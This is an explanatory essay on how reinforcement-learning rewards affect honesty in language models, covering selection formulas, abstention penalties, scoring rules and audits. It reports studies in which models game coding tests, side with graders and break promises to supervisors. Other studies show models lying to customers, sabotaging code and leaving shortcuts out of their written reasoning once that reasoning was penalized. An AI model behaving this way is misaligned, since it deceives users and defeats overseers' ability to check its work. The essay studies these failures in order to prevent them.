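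We can measure this by giving each output *y* a trait score *s*(*y*), such as 1 for a false report of success and 0 for any other report. The ratio ω(*y*) is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. If the step makes an output 50% more likely, its ω is 1.5.

The average trait score after the step equals the average of ω × *s* under the old policy. The average of ω is always 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. The change in the trait is therefore

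average of (ω × *s*) − average of *s*
= average of (ω × *s*) − (average of ω) × (average of *s*)
= covariance of ω and *s*.

The covariance is positive when ω and *s* tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Evolutionary biologists know this formula as the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970.

Suppose 20% of an agent's reports are false, and a training step makes each false report 1.5 times as likely and each other report 0.875 times as likely. The share of false reports rises to 30%. The covariance between whether a report is false (1 if false, 0 otherwise) and the factor by which its likelihood changes is 0.1, which matches the rise of 10 percentage points.

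The formula requires an output to keep the same trait score throughout training. Falsehood meets this requirement, because a false report is false whichever version of the model writes it. An output's honesty can change, because it depends on what the model believes. If training convinces a model that its broken code works, its claim that the code works changes from a lie to an honest mistake. Soubki and colleagues' full equation has a second term for traits that change in this way, but calculating it for honesty would require knowing the model's beliefs before and after each training step.

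### What sets the direction

The formula does not mention reward, so it needs an assumption about how rewards change probabilities. Suppose each step raises an output's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, so that ω = 1 + η(*r* − average reward), where η is the step size. If a share *p* of reports are false, the change in that share is

η × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward of false reports − average reward of other reports).

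In the earlier example, a false report of success earns a reward of 1 and an honest admission of failure earns 0.2. If 20% of reports are false and η is 0.1, one training step raises the share of false reports to 21.3%, or to 32.8% if all rewards are ten times as large. If the two rewards were swapped, the share would fall to 18.7%, or to 7.2% with tenfold rewards. The direction of each step depends on whether honesty or dishonesty earns more, and the reward scale affects only the size of the step.

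The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters because if the model never writes false reports, *p* is zero and training has nothing to strengthen, however large the reward for lying. A large model rarely gives any plausible sentence a probability of exactly zero, but a rare behavior may not appear among the outputs the program samples.

The direction can reverse during training, because average rewards change as the mix of outputs changes. Suppose 80% of a model's reports are honest and earn 0.5, 18% are clumsy lies that the grader catches and that earn 0, and 2% are skillful lies that earn 1. Lies earn only 0.1 on average, so training at first makes the model more honest. As the clumsy lies disappear, the average reward for lying rises, and the skillful lies eventually win. With a KL penalty and β at 1, the best policies are:

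| Reward scale | Honest reports | Clumsy lies | Skillful lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Original rewards | 84.9% | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| Three times as large | 86.0% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Ten times as large | 21.2% | 0.0% | 78.7% |

In this simple model, the relative rewards set the path that the policy follows during training. Larger rewards move the policy along that path faster and, with a fixed KL penalty, also let it go further. If the path later turns toward dishonesty, a short run or a small reward scale can make a model more honest, while a longer run or a larger scale makes it less honest. A developer who sees honesty improve early in training can't assume that the improvement will last.

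### Learning to copy a user's hint

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt also included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not it agreed with the user.

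The versions differed only in how often the user was right, which was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control version had no suggestions. Soubki and colleagues trained three models on each version, for 100 updates each. They then showed each model 512 new questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. A model that ignores the user picks a given wrong answer equally often both times, while a model that always copies the user switches to whichever answer the user suggests.

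At the end of training, suggestions had a measured effect close to zero on models trained without suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. One of the three models trained with suggestions that were right 50% of the time ended up following almost every wrong one, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%.

This pattern fits the rewards that copying earned. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a user who is right 25% of the time earns no more than guessing, and copying one who is right 10% of the time earns less. At 75%, copying earns three times as much as guessing. The versions differed in how often copying led to the reward, but the reward for a correct answer was always 1. A larger reward would have made no difference, because the training method standardized rewards within each group of answers.

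Models trained on the same questions with the same suggestions could still turn out very differently. This may be because a model that happens to learn arithmetic early gains little from copying the suggestions, while one that starts copying early may never get much practice at arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the task was learnable, since models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly.

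A model that repeats a user's wrong answer is being dishonest if it knows the right one, because it is misreporting what it believes. But a model that never learned to multiply may just be trusting the user. The experiment does not distinguish between these cases, but it does show that rewarding only correctness can teach a model to agree with users who are wrong.

The formula's estimates differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average, on a scale where 1 means complete copying. For a fixed trait the formula is true by definition, so the close match mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it. The formula also needs the model's probabilities after the update, so it can explain a past change but not forecast the next one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

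### When a model acts on what the grader rewards

A model that copies users' suggestions has learned a specific habit that its training rewarded. A reward-seeking model has learned the more general habit of adjusting its behavior to what it believes the grader will reward. Sometimes this is visible in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

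Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Researchers could instead tell a model in its prompt what the grader prefers, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs through extra training. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers and trained two copies of the same model on them. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking, which they call the grader gap, was

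rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when users prefer it.

The gap is zero if the model's beliefs about these preferences make no difference, and 100 percentage points if it always sides with the grader. The documents must describe users as having the opposite preference, because otherwise a helpful model might adopt the grader's preferred style on the assumption that users wanted it too. The documents also never showed AI models obeying a grader, so the copies could not just imitate what they had read.

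The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues plausibly attribute this to that model's weak training, but the result also suggests that the measure can overstate loyalty to graders.

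They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

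So far, the preferences concerned matters such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is dishonest. To test honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the other way round. A model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table gives how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts for each figure:

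| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the early checkpoint's rate by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. The late checkpoint followed the grader against the leadership's wishes in both cases, even when that meant being honest. In a second test, where the model would suffer bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint.

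The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore barely changed its behavior, while reading that the grader rewarded honesty changed it greatly. One reading of this result is that the model already expected graders to reward finished work. When it had read that honesty earned the reward, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did, so training had not made it dishonest under all conditions.

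Conditional honesty is still a poor safeguard. A model that keeps promises because it expects a grader to check may break them when it expects no check, or when it expects the grader to reward something else. It would also do well on an honesty test if it recognized the test.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to game coding tests by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average grader gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents never mentioned test files, so the model had apparently learned more than how to edit them. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned gaming more fully.

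### How far the finding extends

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. Training on the documents could also have affected the checkpoints in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the increase came from later checkpoints recalling the documents better or reasoning at greater length, and concluded that neither explained it. Most of their tasks were short, so the results may not extend to tasks that take agents hours.

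A first attempt to repeat the finding in another model, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), found no increase in reward-seeking. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This counts against the idea that any such training makes a model reward-seeking, but it does not contradict the result for o3. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents did not change its behavior.

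None of these experiments varied the size of a reward. The documents described which behavior the grader preferred, but no two differed only in how much more that behavior earned. A reward-seeking model's belief about the size of a reward could affect it as a stake affects a person, so it might make more false reports if it believed they earned more. For a model with simpler habits, only the rewards in its actual training would matter. Researchers could adapt the method to test this by training one copy of a model on documents in which lying earns slightly more than honesty and another on documents in which it earns far more.

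### Varied training

Training on many different tasks could favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model of an agent that can succeed at each task either by learning skills specific to that task or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn the full reward.

On a single task, training favors reasoning about the grader over task-specific skills if that reasoning improves faster, or if it starts out more successful and the skills don't catch up quickly. Training on many tasks can add to this advantage, because practice on one task helps with the others. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. With 10 tasks, the agent gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks that suit each one. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each, but it can still use all 10,000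 to practice working out what a grader rewards.

In the simulations, a strategy that started out rarer could still take over if training included enough different tasks. The model assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help an agent that does think about the grader. *Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions unrealistic.

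Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It separates out the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

The same reasoning applies to desirable strategies. Checking one's work also helps on many tasks, and so would honest reporting if every task rewarded it. Varied training would then favor honesty over task-specific deceptions. But if only some graders can detect a false report, a model that works out which ones can will earn more reward than one that is always honest. Rewarding honesty on a minority of tasks, or in a way a model can predict, could therefore strengthen reward-seeking instead.

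### Penalizing what a model writes

Soubki and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds an unwanted trait subtract a multiple of the trait score from the reward, so that outputs with the trait become less likely. The penalty works only as well as the score measures the trait.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

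This follows from the selection formula. The penalty reduced the reward for outputs that mentioned a shortcut but not for outputs that took the same shortcut silently, so training favored silence. A larger penalty would not have solved the problem, because it would have widened the gap between open and silent shortcuts without raising the reward for honest work relative to silent shortcuts.

Because the run was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, something else in the training may have contributed to the change. The run still matters for honesty because written reasoning is one of the few places where researchers can see that a model does not believe its own report. If a penalty teaches a model to leave out such thoughts, its reports may look more honest without being so.

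### Does gaming crowd out good conduct?

Rewarding a model for one behavior would have an effect similar to crowding out if it damaged the model's conduct elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported something like this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a model about ways to game tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As expected, the model learned to game the tests.

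The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tests had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behavior in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

In another version, the prompt told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to game them, but the misconduct spread much less. The tests and rewards were the same, so the rewards alone cannot explain the spread, which apparently also depended on whether the model learned to treat gaming as permitted or forbidden. This remedy, known as inoculation prompting, is only partial. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others in which undesirable behavior still spread.

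Later replications found little or no spread from gaming to other misconduct. The original result therefore shows that such spread can happen, but not that it usually does. Similarly, learning to game tests affected the two models from Redwood Research to different degrees, making one far more attentive to graders and the other only slightly more.

The selection formula is little help in predicting the spread. It can describe a change in behavior on any set of prompts, but the rewards came only from the coding tasks. A model's behavior on other tasks changes because all its behavior depends on the same weights, and nobody has a reliable formula for how an update on one task affects answers to an unrelated prompt. The rule that relative rewards set the direction of change therefore applies most directly to the kinds of tasks the model trained on.

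MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment somewhat resembles the day-care fine in Haifa, which may have turned lateness from an abuse of goodwill into a service that parents could buy. In both cases, the apparent meaning of an act seems to have mattered as well as what it cost or earned. But at the day-care centers, permission seems to have increased the behavior that the owners wanted to prevent. In the experiment, the model gamed the tests with or without permission, and permission limited the damage to its other behavior. Gneezy and Rustichini counted only late pickups, so nobody knows whether the fined parents became less considerate in other ways.

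Overjustification is a closer parallel, since it holds that people infer their motives from what they do. A person who cheats repeatedly may come to think of himself as a cheat, unless he believes the rules allowed it. A language model has learned from its training text that people who cheat at one thing often behave badly in others, so reinforcing forbidden gaming might also reinforce other bad behavior. This is a plausible explanation of why permission helped, but similar behavior does not show that a model has a self-image.

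The comparison also fails because the daycare owners in Haifa fined parents for being late, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests rewarded the model for gaming. Rewarding gaming is more like paying parents to come late, and crowding out isn't needed to explain why parents would then come late more often. A true parallel would be a model that became less honest because its developer had rewarded honesty.

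The fine and the training reward also worked differently. Parents knew about the fine and decided how to respond, and economists usually assume that an incentive like this leaves people's preferences unchanged. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) distinguishes such incentives from training that changes preferences. In its model, a developer (or an employer or parent) chooses some situations in which to train an agent and prescribes what it should do there. The agent follows its training in those situations and adjusts its preferences in response, then acts on the new preferences everywhere else.

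Because of this, the best training in their model can call for more of a behavior than the developer wants in the trained situations. For example, a developer might train an agent to report even trivial doubts about its code so that it reports serious ones in situations the training did not cover. But the result depends on how the agent's preferences can change. If the developer knows how they can change, and full agreement with the developer's aims is possible, more flexible preferences are better. Otherwise flexibility can do harm, and under pessimistic assumptions the best choice may be milder training or none.

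This difference also affects what happens when a reward ends. Lateness stayed surprisingly high after the Haifa centers cancelled the fine. In a model, we would expect a change in behavior to last, because the weights stay as the rewards left them once training stops. Everyone who uses the finished model therefore sees its behavior after the rewards have ended, and a lasting change in that behavior is not evidence of crowding out.

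Reinforcement learning gives no obvious reason to expect the drop in performance that Gneezy and Rustichini found with very small payments. If each update is proportional to the reward, a small reward for honesty produces a small change toward honesty. An effect like crowding out would need some other cause, such as the model learning that honesty matters only when a grader rewards it.

The late o3 checkpoint behaved somewhat like this, because whether it kept promises depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. However, the early checkpoint also broke many promises, so training had no firm habit of honesty to erode, and the run was not meant to reward honesty. To test for crowding out directly, researchers could take a model that already reports honestly without a reward, reward honest reports on some tasks, and measure its honesty on tasks it believes nobody is grading. If it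 lied more often there than an identical model trained without the honesty reward, the reward would have weakened its habit of honesty.

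## Rewards for truthful reporting: penalties, abstention and scoring rules

To reward honest reports, a developer has to score them, usually without knowing what the model believes. One solution is to set the rewards so that a model earns the most on average by reporting what its actual confidence justifies. The developer then only needs to check whether the model was right.

### Paying for "I don't know"

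Suppose a developer asks the agent which line of the weekday function causes the error. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The agent should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% confident when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3, and 90% when λ is 9.

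Multiplying all three rewards by ten leaves these thresholds unchanged, as does adding the same amount to each. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer are therefore equivalent to rewards of 1, 0 and −1, so a bonus for admitting ignorance can have the same effect as a penalty for being wrong. Raising only the reward for a right answer makes the agent less careful. With λ at 9, raising that reward from 1 to 10 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90% to 47%.

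Most tests of language models set λ to zero, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance.

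A model that states a guess as fact misrepresents its confidence, so guessing is a matter of honesty as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They prove that guessing maximizes the score on ordinary tests, but not that such scoring causes most of the falsehoods models produce. They attribute many errors to an earlier stage of training, in which a model sees some facts too rarely to learn them.

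*TruthRL* (2025) explains how a penalty changes training with GRPO. If one attempt gives a false answer and another says "I don't know", ordinary scoring gives both 0, so training favors neither. Deducting 1 for the false answer makes the model more likely to say "I don't know".

### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of a small model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They gave each copy a different penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 20. The copy trained without a penalty answered wrongly about 15% of the time. The copies with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 did so less than 2% of the time, mostly by declining the hard puzzles.

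They also trained a larger model on competition mathematics, where the cost of caution was easier to see:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first increase in the penalty reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and right answers by one point. The second reduced wrong answers by only three or four more points and right answers by about 25. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

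On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 answered "I don't know" every time. This was not the best policy under that reward, because constant abstention scores 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle even with a penalty of 20. The model probably learned to abstain because abstaining gives the highest reward early in training, when it is often wrong. Once every attempt abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing more to learn from. *KARL* (2026) describes the same trap with a penalty of only 1.

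Other researchers have adjusted the reward for abstaining instead. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), this reward is larger for questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and the method reduces it to discourage excessive refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

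Penalties stated only in a prompt had far less effect than penalties used in training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty, even when more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

A developer might prefer one model that adjusts its caution to the user's request. In an earlier attempt to train such a model with GRPO, the model behaved the same whatever confidence target the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. This division cancels the effect of the penalty's size unless the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Few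 groups contained all three, so the penalty's size rarely affected training.

Removing the division solved this problem but let the largest penalties dominate the updates. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all three rewards by a factor that was smaller for higher targets, and phased it in. The factor doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, but it did affect learning. The model again treated all targets alike when they applied the factor in full from the start, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when they left it out.

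With the gradual version, raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% increased abstention in the smaller of the two models from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A penalty can do little when a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On a test of obscure facts, the model missed its targets by 38 percentage points on average, barely better than the 39 points of a model trained with ordinary rewards.

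Large penalties can also reward understatement. With the penalty λ at 20, an agent that is 94% sure which line is wrong does best to say "I don't know". If the developer wants to know how sure the agent is, asking for a probability and scoring it works better.

### Scoring stated confidence

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true confidence gives the best average score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a common example. It charges the square of the difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is *q*, the average charge is

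*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the agent reports. The second term is zero only if the agent reports its true confidence. If a developer multiplies the score by *k*, an agent that misreports its confidence by *d* loses an extra *kd*² on average. For example, when *k* is 1, an agent that is 60% sure but claims to be 80% sure loses an extra 0.04 on average.

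Now suppose something else in the training rewards confident reports, such as ratings from users who like reassurance. If overstating confidence by *d* earns *bd*, the agent's net gain is

*bd* − *kd*²,

which is highest when *d* = *b*/(2*k*). With *b* at 0.4, the best overstatement is 20 percentage points when *k* is 1 and 2 points when *k* is 10. A larger reward for honesty therefore does make reports more honest, provided that the reward for overstating stays the same. If the training program normalizes the two rewards separately, *k* cancels and raising it has no effect.

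The overstatement never quite disappears, because cutting an exaggeration to a tenth of its size cuts the penalty to a hundredth but the benefit only to a tenth.

### Training with calibration rewards

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Rewarding calibration alone would be dangerous, because a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore paid 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier charge. A calibrated model then earns on average

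*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*²,

so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true confidence.

The formula also limits how large the honesty reward can safely be. With a weight of *k* on the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer earns *q* − *kq*(1 − *q*) on average, which is negative when *q* is below 1 − 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, a model that is less than 50% sure of its best answer earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. If *k* is 10, this happens below 90%. A developer who raises *k* to prevent exaggeration therefore also has to raise the reward for correct answers.

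Damani and colleagues point out a similar problem with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If correctness and this score are weighted equally, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the model is less than about 65% sure.

Researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

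| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy, though a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward had a much larger effect than the instruction.

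The results only partly support the argument about guessing. Before this training, the model's calibration error was 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other datasets. Compared with these baselines, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards improved calibration on the questions used in training and made it worse elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues used a single weight for the Brier penalty, so they did not test whether a larger penalty reduces exaggeration further. A model can also become better calibrated without becoming more honest. The Brier score penalizes a model that sincerely overestimates itself as much as one that knowingly exaggerates, so the training may have improved the model's judgment of its own answers, its candor or both.

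Proper scoring rules don't always work as intended with people. In 2022 the economists David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a widely used one and found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when they were given details of the incentives. Their false reports tended toward the middle of the scale. People may misread the payoffs or look for an answer that seems safe. A model can be trained with a scoring rule without being told the rule, so this finding applies more directly to scoring rules described in a prompt.

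### Audits and penalties

Many reports are too costly to check every time. In Becker's model of crime, applied to reporting, a lie pays when

gain from lying > chance of detection × penalty.

If falsely claiming success earns 0.8 more than admitting failure and an auditor catches one lie in ten, the penalty has to be at least 8 to make lying unprofitable. Doubling the penalty changes the expected payoff from lying by the same amount as doubling the chance of detection.

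GRPO breaks this equivalence because it normalizes rewards within each group of attempts. A huge penalty can't make up for rare detection unless the developer changes that normalization. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four lies and four honest reports. If the auditor catches none of the lies, each lie has an advantage of 1 and each honest report has an advantage of −1. If the auditor catches one, that lie's advantage can't fall below −2.65, even with a penalty of a million, and the other three lies get about the same positive advantage as the honest reports.

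Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a pair of models, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to check it. The solver gains Ω from misconduct and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns *R* for catching misconduct, pays a cost *a* for every audit and loses a further *f* if the work turns out to be sound. In the basic model, audits always reach the right verdict. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when

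chance of an audit = Ω/*L*, and share of honest work = (*R* − *a*)/(*R* + *f*).

The solver's penalty appears only in the first formula. Suppose Ω is 0.8, *R* is 1, *a* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.2. Raising the penalty from 2 to 8 cuts the rate of auditing from 40% to 10%, but the share of honest work stays at 75%. A harsher penalty discourages misconduct at first, but the auditor then finds so little that checking is no longer worthwhile, and misconduct returns. Raising the auditor's reward for catching misconduct to 4 increases the share of honest work to 93%.

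Penalties therefore depend on the overseer also having a reason to keep checking. A developer can avoid this problem by having a program check a fixed share of reports at random. Larger penalties then deter lying, as Becker's model predicts. The problem arises when the overseer is a model whose training rewards it for saving effort. Even then, the equilibrium is only a rough guide, because Agarwal and colleagues show that behavior need not settle there.

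A program therefore adjusted the rewards during training, trying eight sets and favoring those that gave the best results. The solver wrote code or abstained, and the auditor could write a test intended to expose a bug. Incorrect submissions fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts, but stayed near 60% in two versions with fixed rewards. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver submitted fewer wrong programs than one trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it solved fewer problems because it abstained more.

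Each version ran only once, and an incorrect program is not necessarily a lie. The experiment also changed several rewards at once, so it did not test the prediction that larger penalties reduce auditing.

### Training under conflicting incentives

A more direct test of honesty needs a model that knows the truth and has a reason to deny it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) describes such a test, set in customer service. In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund on a credit card. The researchers first asked the model a neutral question to confirm that it knew this. They then told it privately that such refunds would count against its performance, but did not tell it to lie. Finally, they let it talk to a simulated customer.

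Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied in this situation, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases. When the researchers removed the incentive, every model for which they report results lied in about 2% of cases or fewer.

The researchers then tried to make an older and smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, more honest. One training signal was whether the model gave customers what they were owed, and the other was a second model's judgment of whether it had lied. With each signal, they trained the model either to imitate the best of its own conversations or to prefer better conversations to worse ones. They also tried GRPO with the first signal.

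| Rewarded behavior | Training method | Lied before | Lied after | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the customer what was owed | Imitation | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| Giving the customer what was owed | Preference | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Giving the customer what was owed | GRPO | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
| Not lying, according to the judge | Imitation | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
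| Not lying, according to the judge | Preference | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |

Only the first method clearly reduced lying, and the model still lied in two out of five cases. That method rewarded what the model did for the customer rather than what it said. Rewarding the right action may have removed the motive for lying, since an agent that grants a refund has no reason to invent an excuse for refusing it.

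The other methods may still work, because the GRPO run lasted only 50 steps and most of the intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement. Rewarding the model for serving the company instead of the customer did not clearly increase lying. None of the versions varied the size of the reward.

Imitation training on the judge's labels, meant to make the model honest, raised the share of its lies that succeeded from 41% to 76% in conversations where it had no incentive to lie. A lie usually counted as successful if the customer did not notice it and did not get what they were owed. Imitation training meant to make the model lie raised the share to 77%, so the increase probably came from something the two sets of training conversations had in common rather than from the behavior they were meant to reward.

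### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge in these experiments, GPT-5.1, agreed with human annotators on about 93% of a sample of 60 conversations, but they rejected 9% of its accusations of lying. To see how such errors affect a penalty, let *h* be the chance that a judge flags a lie and *f* the chance that it flags an honest report. A lie then pays when

gain from lying > (*h* − *f*) × penalty.

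If lying gains 0.8 and the judge flags 80% of lies (*h* = 0.8) and 10% of honest reports (*f* = 0.1), a penalty above about 1.1 is enough to make honesty the better choice. But *h* varies between lies. If the judge flags only 5% of skillful lies but 10% of honest reports, raising the penalty makes skillful lying even more attractive relative to honesty.

False accusations can also discourage an honest model from reporting. If an honest report of success earns 1 and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of such reports, a penalty of 10 for each flagged report cancels the average gain. The model would do better to say nothing, or to say something too vague to judge.

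Grader errors also weaken abstention rules. With a penalty λ of 9, a model needs more than a 90% chance that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing on average by answering. If the grader instead accepts half of all wrong answers, a penalty of 1 no longer discourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept incorrect bluffs.

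With a proper scoring rule, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that the judge will mark its answer as correct. If the judge tends to accept wrong answers that sound authoritative, the model will get the most reward for stating high confidence in them, and a larger *k* will strengthen that incentive.
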